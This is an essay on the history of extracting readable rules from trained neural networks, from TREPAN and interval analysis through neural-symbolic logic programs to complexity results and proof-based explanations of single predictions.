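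The sample tree for heart disease is easier to read. Its first test diagnoses a patient as healthy if at least 4 of 10 conditions hold, including being female, having a normal resting electrocardiogram and having no chest pain during exercise. Fasting blood sugar above 120 mg/dl also counts towards "healthy", although high blood sugar is a known risk factor for heart disease. The network may have learned a chance pattern from a few hundred patients, or the tree may misdescribe the network. The tree alone can't settle this, but someone with access to the network could do so by changing the blood sugar values in many patients' records and comparing the network's answers.

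Craven and Shavlik argued that their trees were as comprehensible as those of ordinary tree learners, based on how many nodes and conditions the trees contained. They did not test the trees with readers, and user studies of tree readability came later.

### Networks that other people had built

Craven also applied TREPAN to two networks whose builders had not planned for extraction. One of them, trained by Weigend and colleagues, predicted changes in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. On 216 test days, the network predicted the direction correctly 61.6% of the time and a TREPAN tree with five internal nodes 60.6%, a difference of about two days. But the tree's fidelity was only about 80%, so it disagreed with the network on about 43 days.

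Despite those disagreements, trading on the tree's predictions produced almost the same profits and losses as trading on the network's. Many of the network's predictions were close to zero, where a slight difference turns "up" into "down".

Crites and Barto's network controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building by deciding whether each lift should stop at the next floor. A decision tree with four internal nodes chose the same action as the network about 90% of the time, even under traffic patterns not used to build the tree. Most disagreements arose where the network gave stopping and continuing almost equal values. The tree therefore summarises the network's policy better than the 90% figure suggests, but it is least reliable for explaining borderline decisions.

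### The trouble with invented cases

Drawing each feature separately can produce impossible cases. If half of a hospital's patients are men and 10% of all its patients are pregnant, a program that draws sex and pregnancy independently will make 5% of its invented patients pregnant men. The network's training data included no such patients, so training did not shape its answers for them, and the tree may use some of its few nodes to describe those answers.

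Craven saw the effect in data from a telephone company, where a group of 20 networks diagnosed faults in local lines by voting on each case. Many of the features depended on one another, and TREPAN's trees reached a fidelity of 89.3% with invented cases and over 95% without them. The invented cases clearly helped on three of the six tasks in the thesis (heart disease, promoters and the pronunciation of English words) and made little difference on protein coding and voting. They are therefore worth using on balance, but users have to check whether they help on a particular task.

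The thesis version of TREPAN can partly remedy this by re-estimating the frequencies at each node from the training examples that reach it. After a test on sex, for example, the branch for men would contain no pregnant patients, so the program would stop generating them there. This should help whenever a test has already separated the features that depend on each other, but on all six tasks the trees were almost exactly as faithful with re-estimation as without it.

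Craven got worse results when he ignored the frequencies altogether and drew every possible value equally often. Fidelity fell considerably on three tasks, most of all on the telephone data, because the program refined the tree for cases that hardly ever occur. He suggested that better cases could come from a statistical model that includes the known dependencies between features, or from real data for which nobody knows the correct answer, such as the many DNA sequences that biologists had not yet characterised. TREPAN can use such unlabelled cases because it needs only the network's answer.

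Choosing likely cases also means that the tree mainly describes how the network handles those cases. Craven chose this focus deliberately because he expected that no short tree could match a network everywhere. A user who applies the tree to an unusual patient is therefore relying on the part that the program worked on least.

Even if the cases TREPAN invents are perfectly realistic, nothing guarantees that its tree will match the network on cases it has not tried. The network could give the same answer to fifty-two cases at a leaf and a different answer to the fifty-third. Craven looked for a guarantee in learning theory, which studies how many examples a program needs to be probably approximately correct, but the results he found applied only to restricted kinds of tree. One algorithm, by Auer and colleagues, finds a two-level tree that is very probably close to the best of that size, but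 the computation grows exponentially with the number of levels. The algorithm also needs a large enough sample of real cases, and TREPAN invents cases so that it can work without one.

### Proving a rule with intervals

Thrun wanted rules that a program could prove. His method, validity interval analysis, assigns each unit in a network an interval within which its output must lie, then works out what the intervals in one layer imply for those in the next.

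A logistic unit with two inputs, a and b, might have the net input 4a + 4b − 6. If both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1, the net input is at least 3.6 + 3.6 − 6 = 1.2 and at most 4 + 4 − 6 = 2. The logistic function always rises with its input, so the output must lie between about 0.77 and 0.88. If an output above 0.5 means "yes", this proves the rule "if a and b are both at least 0.9, the answer is yes" for all of the infinitely many cases it covers, which TREPAN could not do by testing even a million of them.

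Thrun's program reaches such a conclusion by contradiction. It assumes that the inputs satisfy the rule's conditions but the network gives the opposite answer, which means an output between 0 and 0.5. But the forward calculation puts the output between 0.77 and 0.88. The two ranges do not overlap, so no such case exists and the rule holds.

The program also carries intervals backward. Take the more general rule "if a is at least 0.9, the answer is yes", where b can be anything from 0 to 1. Assume again that the output is at most 0.5. The net input must then be at most 0, so a + b can be at most 1.5. Since a is at least 0.9, b can be at most 0.6. This narrows the interval for b from [0, 1] to [0, 0.6], but some values remain, so the program has found no contradiction. In this case the rule is false, because a = 0.9 and b = 0 give an output of about 0.08. The backward step also shows that adding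 the condition "b is above 0.6" would make the rule correct.

For a network with several layers, the program repeats the forward and backward steps, layer by layer, until the intervals stop shrinking. Each step uses linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under set limits. Gallant had already tested rules by carrying intervals forward. The backward steps make the intervals narrower, so Thrun's program can prove rules that Gallant's cannot.

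To refute a rule completely, the program can assume the rule's conclusion and look for a contradiction. If it finds one, the network gives the opposite answer to every case the rule covers. If neither this assumption nor its opposite leads to a contradiction, the rule stays undecided. The network may give both answers within the region, or the method may be too conservative to decide.

The caution comes from treating the layers separately. Suppose one input feeds two hidden units in opposite ways, so their outputs always add up to 1, and a second input feeds another such pair. The output unit adds up all four outputs and subtracts 1.9, so its net input is always 0.1 and the answer is always yes. But if each hidden unit can range from 0.12 to 0.88, the program has to allow for all four being at 0.12 together, which would make the net input about −1.4. This combination can never occur, but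 the separate intervals don't exclude it, so the program cannot prove that the answer is always yes.

### The robot arm

Thrun tried the method on a network trained on 8,192 examples to predict the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its five joints. A position was safe if the tip was not below the surface of the table the arm stood on. The program started from a random set of angles that no rule yet covered. It then widened the range for each joint in small steps as long as it could prove that the network's answer, safe or unsafe, stayed the same.

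From one safe position, the program obtained the rule that the arm is safe if the second joint is at 90.5 degrees or less and the third is at 27.3 degrees or less. The rule initially had ten limits, an upper and a lower one for each joint, but only these two remained. It covers 17.1% of all possible positions.

Few rules were this general. On average, the first 10 covered 30.2% of the positions, the first 100 covered 47.8%, the first 1,000 61.6% and the first 10,000 84.4%. (Thrun writes that 11 rules covered over 50%, which conflicts with these figures from his table.) Each rule describes a box with straight sides, but the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved. Filling the space near the curve therefore takes ever smaller boxes, and no finite number will fill it completely.

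Researchers call an extraction method sound if every rule it produces is guaranteed to hold for the network. Thrun's rules meet this standard, but they may not hold for the robot arm itself. If the network's estimate of the tip's height is wrong, an arm that follows a proven rule can still hit the table.

### What each method gives up

Smolensky's theory implied that no description of a network in terms of concepts could be complete, precise and readable at once. TREPAN produces a short description that covers every case, but some of its answers differ from the network's. Thrun's method produces precise rules, but its 10,000 rules for a robot arm were too many for anyone to read and still left out 15.6% of the positions. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik also criticized the method for having no way to search for concise sets of rules.

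Thrun doubted that anyone would find a technique for turning arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description". He conceded that his method was slow, since every proof requires many rounds of linear programming. The method also needs the network's weights, and units whose outputs rise steadily with their inputs, whereas TREPAN only has to run cases through the network and makes no assumptions about what is inside.

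The two approaches could in principle work together. Thrun proposed using a tree-learning program to suggest rules and then checking them with his intervals. He also named Craven and Shavlik's 1994 search as a source of candidates. A leaf of a TREPAN tree could supply a candidate too, because the tests on the path to it form the conditions of a rule. Craven considered using interval analysis to answer TREPAN's queries but decided against it, because querying single cases was simpler and took less computation, and because he feared that the intervals would confirm only rules that were narrower than necessary.

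## How extraction became the agreed route, 1995 to 1999

By 1995, researchers had published many methods for extracting rules from networks, but they described and tested them in different ways. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, at the Queensland University of Technology in Brisbane, tried to organize the field in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (1995). They started from the claim that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some form of explanation. They reviewed only remedies that involved inserting rules into networks, extracting rules from them, or using networks to refine rules. Baron's 1994 survey had been broader because it also covered studies of what hidden units represent.

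### A common scheme

The same three researchers restated their scheme in a chapter of *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks* (Dybowski and Gant, 2001). The scheme has five dimensions, and the table shows how they apply to TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's program for describing a network as a decision tree.

| Dimension | What it covers | TREPAN |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the rules | If-then rules, M-of-N rules, fuzzy rules, decision trees | A decision tree with M-of-N tests |
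| Translucency | How far the method uses the network's weights and structure | Pedagogical: it uses only the network's answers |
| Special training | Whether the method works only on a particular kind of network | None needed |
| Quality of the rules | Accuracy, fidelity, consistency, comprehensibility | On heart disease, 81.8% accuracy and 94.1% fidelity, with at most 15 internal nodes |
| Cost | How the computation grows with the size of the problem | At least 1,000 cases for each test in the tree |

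A method can also be decompositional on the second dimension, or eclectic if it combines the two approaches. The Brisbane group's own DEDEC is eclectic because it uses the network's weights to rank the inputs by importance, then learns rules from the network's outputs for selected cases.

Some methods fit this dimension badly. The chapter in Dybowski and Gant defines pedagogical methods as those that assume no knowledge of the network's architecture. Thrun's interval analysis needs the network's weights at every step, yet the chapter presents it as the epitome of the pedagogical approach because its rules connect inputs directly to outputs. Craven and Shavlik's 1994 program needs a routine to check whether a proposed rule agrees with the network. The chapter classes the program as decompositional if that routine is Fu's search through the weights, but a few pages later it calls the same combination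 a prominent example of an eclectic method.

The Brisbane survey's vocabulary was influential but not universal. In his Oxford thesis, *Explanation from Neural Networks*, Corbett-Clark (1998) gave Thrun's method its own category, "functional", for methods that work out what range of outputs a range of inputs can produce. He also noted that researchers seldom used the survey's other dimensions. In Poland, Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* compared methods in almost the same terms as the survey. But Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, used three dimensions of their own, and called methods "local" if they described single units and "global" if they described the whole network.

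### Four measures of quality

Three of the survey's measures, accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility, came from Towell and Shavlik, and Andrews and his co-authors added consistency. In the 2001 chapter, a method is consistent if it produces the same rules whenever it runs on the same network. TREPAN could fail this test because it generates its cases at random.

Consistency is desirable because a doctor who gets two different explanations of the same network will not know which to use. However, even a perfectly consistent method can produce the same wrong rules every time. It may also extract different rules after the network is retrained on the same patients, because training usually starts from random weights and the new network will usually differ from the old one.

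The chapter defines fidelity ambiguously, as the percentage agreement between the "generalization performance" of the network and that of the rules. This could mean how often the two give the same output for the same case, which is the usual definition. It could also mean how close their accuracies are, in which case a rule set that is wrong as often as the network would score perfectly, even if the two disagreed on many cases.

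The survey measured comprehensibility by the size of the rule set. A system called Fuzzy ARTMAP did well by this measure on data about diabetes, with six rules that were right 76% of the time. One rule concludes that diabetes is very likely if eight conditions hold, including a medium to high glucose level and a below-medium score on the "diabetes pedigree function", which reflects family history. A doctor would question the last condition, because a weak family history should make diabetes less likely, but counting conditions does not detect this problem.

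The survey acknowledged that a method might not be able to do well on every measure at once. For patient monitoring and automated diagnosis, it recommended putting accuracy and fidelity first, possibly at the expense of comprehensibility. This is reasonable if engineers will check the rules by computer, but less so if the rules are meant to help a nurse or doctor decide whether to trust an alarm.

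Mostefa Golea described a more basic conflict in 1996. Suppose that a disease depends only on symptom A, but A, B and C almost always occur together. A network might learn to answer "disease" when at least two of the three are present, and it would be right about nearly every patient. A set of ordinary rules that is faithful to the network needs "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C". A program that learns directly from the patients' records could find the single rule "A", which is just as accurate and much shorter.

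In this example, extraction gives the better account of the network but the worse one of the disease. Which account matters depends on what the user wants, and the survey's scheme has no dimension for that.

### From Brisbane to the workshops

Diederich had turned to extraction by the time he co-wrote the survey. In 1992 he had proposed networks with built-in explanation components, but by the end of 1994 he had co-authored two extraction methods, DEDEC and RULENEG.

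As Duch describes it, RULENEG takes a case that the existing rules get wrong, reverses one yes-or-no input at a time, and checks the network's answer. Every input whose reversal changes the answer becomes a condition of a new rule. Suppose a network answers "yes" when at least two of its three inputs are on. In a case where only the first two are on, reversing either changes the answer, but reversing the third does not. The new rule is "if the first and second inputs are on, answer yes", which is correct.

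But if all three inputs are on, reversing any one of them doesn't change the answer. The procedure then produces a rule with no conditions, which would give "yes" for every input. Klimasauskas's sensitivity analysis had the same problem when two facts were each enough to settle a decision. Still, unlike Diederich's explanation components, RULENEG could extract rules from a network that someone else had trained.

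In 1996, researchers held two workshops on rule extraction, one at the University of Sussex and the other at NIPS, a leading conference on neural networks. The Brisbane university published the proceedings of the NIPS workshop. The NIPS programme included work by Saito and Nakano on extracting scientific laws instead of if-then rules. The hidden units in their network multiplied powers of the inputs, so each weight was an exponent that a person could read directly. They used this network to recover Kepler's third law, which states that a planet's orbital period is proportional to its distance from the sun raised to the power 1.5.

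Journals also published related work together. The 1995 survey appeared in an issue of *Knowledge-Based Systems* with papers on adding meaningful units to rule-based networks and on using decision trees to set up a network before training. In 1998, *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* published several papers on networks and rules in the issue before the one that carried the survey's sequel.

By 1997 there were so many extraction methods that Tickle, Golea and colleagues (1997), in *The truth is in there*, wrote of a "proliferation" of techniques and argued that the field needed a rigorous taxonomy. They also distinguished between two things that networks lacked: an explanation of how the network reached a particular decision, and a readable statement of everything it had learned. Most extraction methods supplied the readable statement.

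In their sequel, *The truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) extended the taxonomy to recurrent networks and to other forms of explanation, such as finite automata. Schellhammer and colleagues, including Diederich, extracted an automaton from a language network the same year. Tickle and colleagues' main complaint was that the field lacked a consistent theoretical basis and had been, until recently, "a disparate collection of empirical results".

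Early theoretical work included proofs that finding the best rules can be extremely hard. Peter Bartlett showed that a network can classify new cases well as long as its weights are small, even if it has more hidden units than it needs. The 2001 chapter concludes that even a network that classifies new cases well may contain hidden units that do not stand for any separate concept, which is awkward for decompositional methods.

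The chapter also lists practical questions that were still open, including which method was best for problems with measurements instead of yes-or-no inputs, and whether extraction beat direct learning across all kinds of problem. Researchers agreed that they should extract rules, but they didn't agree on how, and no method dominated.

### Why they chose rules

Researchers who extracted rules from neural networks had inherited both the rules and the demand for explanation from expert systems. In *Explaining reasoning*, Southwick (1991) reported that builders of expert systems generally agreed that a useful system must be able to explain its reasoning. The 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues cites a 1977 paper on MYCIN's rules, Gallant's 1988 paper on MACIE and several 1989 studies of explanation in expert systems.

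In 2001 the same authors called even limited explanations "absolutely crucial" for users' acceptance of expert systems. In support they cited only the 1977 paper, which appeared before Teach and Shortliffe asked physicians what they wanted. The need for explanation was therefore more a shared belief than an established finding about users.

But they knew of critics who had found printed chains of rules rigid, repetitive and written at the wrong level of detail, and they wrote that extraction should avoid these faults. Their four measures cannot show whether it avoided them, because none involves a user.

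Most extracted rule sets also had no chain of reasoning to trace with a command like HOW, which MYCIN's users had relied on. Diederich (2008) points out in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* that programs rarely apply extracted rules in sequence, since each rule usually leads straight from the inputs to an answer.

By 1998, the popularity of rules had become one of the arguments for using them. Corbett-Clark noted that almost every method he reviewed produced if-then rules. The exceptions, such as sensitivity analysis, gave insight but in his view did not explain why the network put a particular case in a particular class. He therefore assumed rules were the most suitable form of explanation.

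Extraction also promised to explain an accurate network without making it less accurate. Craven and Shavlik's program, TREPAN, leaves the network unchanged, and they presented its generality as an advance on earlier work. In their data-mining article, they argued for using networks because they suit some problems better than other learning methods do.

Many other methods did change the network. Towell and Shavlik's algorithm averages the weights and retrains the biases. Rudy Setiono's method prunes the network first, and in one test on DNA it cut the number of weights from 1,220 to 16. Corbett-Clark concluded that most extraction methods were new learning algorithms based on a network, and so could not be said to explain the original network. This objection is strongest against methods that replace smooth units with on-off switches without checking the effect. It applies less to Setiono's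 method, because that method monitors performance on the training data as it prunes.

The networks' advantage in accuracy was also less certain than the argument for extraction implied. Dybowski and Gant quote Jeremy Wyatt's summary of StatLog, a large European comparison of learning methods on 22 datasets. A neural network was the most accurate method on only one, a DNA dataset. Traditional statistical methods did best on 15, including all three medical datasets. But the StatLog researchers judged that carefully used networks were at or near the top in nearly all cases. Where a simpler model is as accurate as a network, extraction has no extra accuracy to preserve, and a user who wants rules can learn them directly from the data.

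Extraction was also attractive because it served people with different aims. The 2001 chapter lists six benefits: explaining answers to users, extending networks to safety-critical work, checking software, anticipating where a network will fail on new cases, discovering scientific relationships, and supplying knowledge to symbolic systems. Ludermir (1998), in *Extracting Rules From Neural Networks*, argued for extraction as an aid to data mining and to designing expert systems, and did not put explanation first.

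This breadth helps explain the field's growth, but it also hid disagreements about what counted as success. Rules that correct a network's mistakes are welcome in an expert system, but checking the network requires rules that reproduce those mistakes. The benefit for software checking was more of a hope, since the chapter acknowledges that extraction methods could only give an engineer rules to compare with the network's specification, not prove that the network met it.

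Later accounts rank these aims more clearly than the early papers do. Diederich wrote in 2008 that explanation for users was the primary objective, with transparency a close second. He also linked early extraction to explanation-based generalisation, in which a program proves that one example fits a concept and turns the proof into a general rule. Explanation may have been the primary objective of some projects, but Gallant's main aim had been to save the labour of writing rules by hand.

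Extraction had another advantage that its supporters did not list. A program could calculate all four measures, so a researcher could compare two methods in an afternoon without recruiting readers. It is hard to show that this influenced anyone's choice, but it fits how researchers reported their results. They gave accuracy to a tenth of a per cent but guessed how much a person could read. Corbett-Clark, for example, thought a dozen or so rules was "probably an acceptable maximum" but cited no test with readers.

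The rival approaches also had weaknesses. Diederich's explanation components required a specially designed network, and methods that ranked the inputs by importance did not identify which combination of facts led to an answer. But many extraction methods also required special designs. RULEX, which Andrews developed with Shlomo Geva, works on networks whose hidden units each respond to one box-shaped region of cases, so each unit can be turned into a rule. Fuzzy ARTMAP and Towell and Shavlik's KBANN had similar restrictions. The argument against special designs therefore favoured methods like TREPAN, not extraction in general.

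Rankings of inputs could also be more useful than this argument implies. The 2001 chapter accepts that just knowing which inputs matter may give a user considerable insight. It cites Robert Holte's finding that two or fewer attributes were often enough to classify cases acceptably.

### Those who preferred something else

The agreement on rules was largely limited to people who worked on explanation, and many users of neural networks did not work on it. The 2001 chapter appeared in a book of fourteen chapters, and the book's editors name only three that address the "black box" problem.

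The editors, Dybowski and Gant, did not think every network needed an explanation. They argued that people would generally approve a statistical model for prediction if extensive tests showed it was accurate over a wide range of cases and someone kept monitoring it, and they saw no reason to treat a neural network differently. They wanted rules mainly for discovering new relationships in data. Their position is stronger for routine prediction than for an unusual patient, because a doctor cannot tell from a network's accuracy over many cases whether it is right about that patient.

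They also distinguished three kinds of interpretation: a summary of how each input affects the answer, a complete set of if-then rules, and a step-by-step account of how the answer follows from the inputs. Most extraction researchers pursued only the second. The third is closest to what MYCIN had offered.

Other researchers preferred to explain networks with plots. Corbett-Clark describes how William Baxt changed one input at a time in a network that diagnosed heart attacks, and plotted the effects over many patients. For some inputs, the effects fell into two distinct groups, depending on the patient's other symptoms and test results. A single importance score would have averaged the two groups, and a short rule might have missed one of them. Baxt commented that the relationships often made little clinical sense, although the network was very accurate. Tony Plate and colleagues later extended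 such plots to continuous inputs.

Corbett-Clark kept rules but based them on prototypes, or typical cases. A new case satisfies a rule if it is close enough to the prototype, where the distance is the sum of the differences on each input:

distance = |x₁ − p₁| + |x₂ − p₂| + …

Ordinary rules describe boxes, which fit a sloping boundary as badly as they fitted the curved one in Thrun's robot-arm problem. If a network classifies a case as positive whenever its two non-negative inputs add up to less than 1, no finite number of boxes describes the positive region exactly. One prototype rule does, because the positive cases are those less than 1 away from the point (0, 0) when distance is measured as the sum of the two inputs.

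His final explanations were short, with two rules each for heart disease and diabetes, partly because he allowed them to leave some cases unexplained. A reader also has to add up distances to apply them, which is less natural than checking a list of conditions. By comparison, Corbett-Clark reports that a method using boxes needed 947 rules to reach 88% accuracy on a problem with only two inputs, where the network scored 96%.

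Another alternative was to avoid complicated networks. Craven and Shavlik gave equal weight to extraction and to methods that directly learn simple, easily understood networks. People can read such a network directly, so there is no separate description whose fidelity needs checking, but a simple network may be less accurate on a hard problem. Kolen's objection was more radical. He doubted that the automata extracted from recurrent networks described anything in the networks at all.

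Diederich later accepted part of the critics' case, writing in 2008 that the large rule sets extracted from networks offered "limited or no explanation capability" and that a typical example or an analogy could sometimes explain more. In *Knowledge extracted from trained neural networks*, Yao (2005) had already described what people should do with extracted rules as an open research question.

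## Proofs that extracted rules are correct, and what they cost

Researchers in the 1990s mostly judged extracted rules by counting how often the rules agreed with the network. Thrun's interval analysis was one of the few methods that could prove a rule correct. A group of logicians instead started with a set of rules and built networks that provably gave the same results. They then worked out how much they could still prove after training had changed the weights.

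### A network that performs one step of inference

In 1994, Hölldobler and Kalinke published a way to translate any propositional logic program into a neural network. Such a program is a list of if-then rules about statements that are either true or false. In their 2005 survey, *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, Bader and Hitzler explain that the network computes the program's consequence operator. This operator takes the statements that are currently true and returns the conclusion of every rule whose conditions they meet.

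Take a program with two rules:

1. It is raining.
2. The street is wet if it is raining and the street is not covered.

The first rule has no conditions, so it states a fact. The network has an input unit and an output unit for each of the three statements (raining, covered, wet) and a hidden unit for each rule. Every unit is a step unit, which switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The hidden unit for rule 1 has no incoming links and a threshold of −0.5, so it is always on. The unit for rule 2 has a weight of 1 from "raining", a weight of −1 from "covered" and a threshold of 0.5, so it switches on only if it is raining and the street is not covered. When a hidden unit is on, it switches on the output unit for its rule's conclusion.

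The network outputs only "raining" when every input is off. If the outputs become the next inputs, the second step gives "raining" and "wet", and so does every later step, so the network has settled on the statements that the program implies. Some programs never settle, such as the rule "p if not p", which switches p on and off forever. Bader and Hitzler note that the result holds only under restrictions on how the rules are written.

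Anyone can read the rules off such a network, because each hidden unit stands for a rule. However, back-propagation cannot train it, because a small change in a weight usually doesn't change a step unit's output. In the late 1990s, Garcez and Zaverucha replaced the step units with smooth ones to create CILP, which starts from a logic program and learns from examples. As with KBANN, training can change what the hidden units stand for, so new rules have to be extracted afterwards.

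These networks handle only a fixed list of statements. A rule such as "whoever buys something owns it" applies to any number of people and things, and a program with such rules can imply infinitely many statements, too many to give each its own unit. Bader and Hitzler describe a workaround that represents the whole set of true statements as a single real number. For example, the nth decimal digit could be 1 if the nth statement is true. Researchers proved that ordinary networks could approximate many such programs as closely as desired, but no one published a practical way to construct the networks until 2005.

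### Sound extraction

Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, added the extraction step and proved that it is sound, meaning that every extracted rule holds for the network. Testing the network on every possible input would guarantee this, but soon becomes impossible. Their method orders the inputs so that the result for one can settle the results for others.

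Take the small unit from earlier that switches on for "A or B, and not C". If "not C" replaces C as an input, all three conditions favour switching on, and making another condition true can never switch the unit off. A program can then work downwards from the most favourable case:

1. With A, B and "not C" all true, the unit is on.
2. With only A and B true, it is off. It must therefore also be off with A alone, with B alone and with nothing true, so those three cases need no queries.
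3. With A and "not C" true, it is on.
4. With B and "not C" true, it is on.
5. With only "not C" true, it is off.

Five queries settle all eight cases and prove two rules, "A and not C" and "B and not C".

The saving is limited. Suppose a network has 20 inputs and answers "yes" when at least 11 of them are favourable. The program has to query every case with exactly 10 or 11 favourable inputs, because the answers to these cases cannot be inferred from the answers to any others. There are 352,716 such cases, about a third of the 1,048,576 possible.

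The order also requires that each input always changes the answer in the same direction, as it does in what Garcez and colleagues call a regular network. They prove that extraction from regular networks is sound and complete, so the rules account for everything the network does. Ordinary training often produces networks that are not regular. An input may have a positive weight into one hidden unit and a negative weight into another, so switching it on can change the answer either way, depending on the other inputs.

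Garcez and colleagues show that such a network always contains regular parts. The simplest example is a single unit, because each of its inputs has only one weight, and so only one sign. They extract rules from each part and combine them in a way that keeps them sound. They claim completeness only for regular networks. Examining parts of a network separately can miss rules, as happened with Thrun's method.

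In tests on standard examples and real-world problems, the rules could reach very high fidelity to the network. For a regular network, the proof guarantees perfect agreement. For other networks, a sound set of rules can fail to match the network only on cases that no rule covers, so fidelity measures how much the rules leave out.

Soundness also deals with a weakness in Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules, which rarely reproduced the network's mistakes. If a network mistakes an ordinary stretch of DNA for a promoter, any sound rule that covers that stretch must give the same wrong answer. A biologist who suspected an error could then see which conditions led to it.

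### Extraction in the neural-symbolic cycle

Bader and Hitzler placed this work in a diagram they called the neural-symbolic learning cycle. It has the same three steps as Shavlik's 1992 scheme for refining rules: insertion, training and extraction. The extracted rules go back to the symbolic system that supplied the original rules, and that system can then use them further. They used the cycle to organise the field, and wrote that most work on integrated systems addressed some part of the cycle.

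Extraction is the only route in the diagram from the network back to symbols, so any explanation of what the network has learned has to come that way. Garcez and colleagues had already written that extraction could give networks an "explanation capability". Bader and Hitzler had broader reasons, objecting that knowledge hidden in weights was not directly accessible for analysis, reuse or improvement. The extracted knowledge in their cycle goes to a symbolic system rather than a person, so a logic program with thousands of rules that nobody could read would still complete the cycle.

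### When there is one best set of rules

Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler, in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to shorten the rules while keeping them exact. They started from the crudest method, which tries every combination of inputs and writes a separate rule for each resulting conclusion. For a network with two inputs, p and q, this might give "q if p and not q" and "q if p and q". When p is true, the conclusion holds whether or not the input q is true, so "q if p" can replace both rules.

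Lehmann and colleagues asked whether such simplification always leads to the same result. It does if the rules do not contain "not". To see why, suppose two programs always reach the same conclusions and neither contains a redundant rule, but only the first contains "h if a and b". The second must also conclude h when only a and b are true, so it needs a more general rule, say "h if a". The first must then conclude h from a alone, so it must also contain a rule at least that general. That would make "h if a and b" redundant, which contradicts the assumption, so the two programs must be identical. They also show that this program is the shortest possible. The result extends to regular networks, because conditions such as "not C" can be renamed as separate inputs.

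If the rules need "not", there may be several shortest programs. In one of the paper's examples, a conclusion depends on three inputs, p, q and r. Two programs each have one rule for when p and r are both true and another for when both are false. The third rule is "q and not p" in one program and "q and r" in the other. Both programs match the network exactly and have the same length, but they lead to different explanations when q and r are true and p is false. In the first program, the conclusion holds because q is true and p is false. In the second, it holds because q and r are true. Both programs can be proved correct, so a proof of correctness is no basis for choosing between these explanations.

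The paper's faster program, which always adds the rule that settles the most remaining cases, does not always find a shortest set of rules. On one problem with four inputs, it could produce six rules with 17 conditions or five rules with 14, depending on how it broke ties.

### How hard extraction can be

Golea (1996), in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*, examined how much computation extraction needs. The answer can be discouraging because extraction is linked to Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. No known method solves every case of this problem in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the formula's length.

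For any logical formula, it is easy to build a network that answers "yes" for exactly the assignments that make the formula true. If there are none, the network always answers "no", so the shortest complete set of rules for "yes" is empty exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. A program that always found the shortest rules in polynomial time could therefore determine just as quickly whether any assignment makes a formula true. This makes finding the shortest complete set of rules NP-hard.

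Even checking a single rule can be hard. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, considers networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. He shows how to turn a formula into a network whose output reaches 1 for some input if the formula can be true, and stays at 0 if it cannot. The rule "if every input lies between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is then correct exactly when the formula has no solution. Checking rules for such networks is co-NP-complete. One counterexample is enough to disprove a wrong rule, but nobody knows a way to confirm every correct rule in polynomial time. The same is true of M-of-N rules. (Wurm writes that he knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Thrun had proved rules about a robot arm three decades before.)

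These results describe the worst case. The proofs use networks constructed to encode logic problems, not networks trained on data such as patient records or DNA sequences. The theorems don't show how often training produces a network that is hard to analyse. They also set no limit on what a program can do with a network of a particular size, since they concern how the amount of computation grows as networks get larger.

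Wurm's proof for networks with yes-or-no inputs is even less relevant to practice than the one for ReLU networks. He puts the whole formula into the condition of the rule and adds an impossible conclusion, so all the difficulty lies in the rule and the network could be anything. Extracted rules usually have simple conditions, as does the rule in the ReLU proof, where the network is complicated.

Some models with a reputation for being readable face similar difficulties. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) considers the problem of taking an input that receives a positive answer and finding the fewest features that could stay on, with all the others off, without changing that answer. It proves that this problem is NP-hard for Boolean neural networks, random forests and even decision lists, which are if-then rules that a program tries in order.

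### A quiet decade

Extraction lost much of its audience in the 2000s. Lehmann recalls in *Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, a page about his student work from 2005, that "not many people cared about the topic at that time". Work in the field continued, and Hölldobler gave a keynote on logic programs and neural networks at NeSy (2005), a workshop on neural-symbolic learning and reasoning.

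Nobody seems to have studied the reasons, but several are likely. Many machine learning researchers had moved from neural networks to other methods, especially support vector machines, and Diederich's 2008 book applied extraction to those. Progress had also slowed. Jacobsson found that nobody had clearly improved on the first method for recurrent networks, and the Brisbane group had found no dominant method for feedforward ones. The logicians could offer proofs, but mainly for networks with yes-or-no inputs, and each added input could double the number of cases to consider.

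### Proving the reasons for one answer

The search for proofs resumed with *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), in which Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and colleagues took on the smaller task of explaining a single answer instead of the whole model. A formal explanation here is a set of input values that guarantees the answer, whatever values the other inputs take. Gallant's MACIE had produced the same kind of justification in the 1980s by adding up the weights of a single unit, but for a network with several layers, a program called a verifier has to prove that the guarantee holds.

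Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. A network takes three inputs, each between 0 and 1. Given the inputs 0, 1 and 1, it scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46, so it chooses class 2. If the second and third inputs stay at 1 and the first varies freely, the score for class 1 stays between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. These ranges do not overlap, so fixing the second and third inputs guarantees the answer, although fixing the third alone is enough.

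The standard procedure starts with every input fixed and tries to free them one at a time. Each time, the verifier checks whether the answer could then change. If not, the input stays free. The resulting explanation is called minimal because no single input can be removed from it without losing the guarantee, but it need not be the smallest one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where fixing the second and third inputs is a minimal explanation, but fixing only the first would also work. The order in which the program tries the inputs determines which explanation the user receives. Finding a good order requires knowing which inputs matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show.

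The proofs catch errors that sampling misses. Bassan and colleagues compared their method with Anchors and SIS, which also look for sufficient sets of inputs but test them only on samples. On three image tasks, at most 25% of the sets from Anchors and SIS guaranteed the answer. On small photographs, the figure was 3% for Anchors and zero for SIS.

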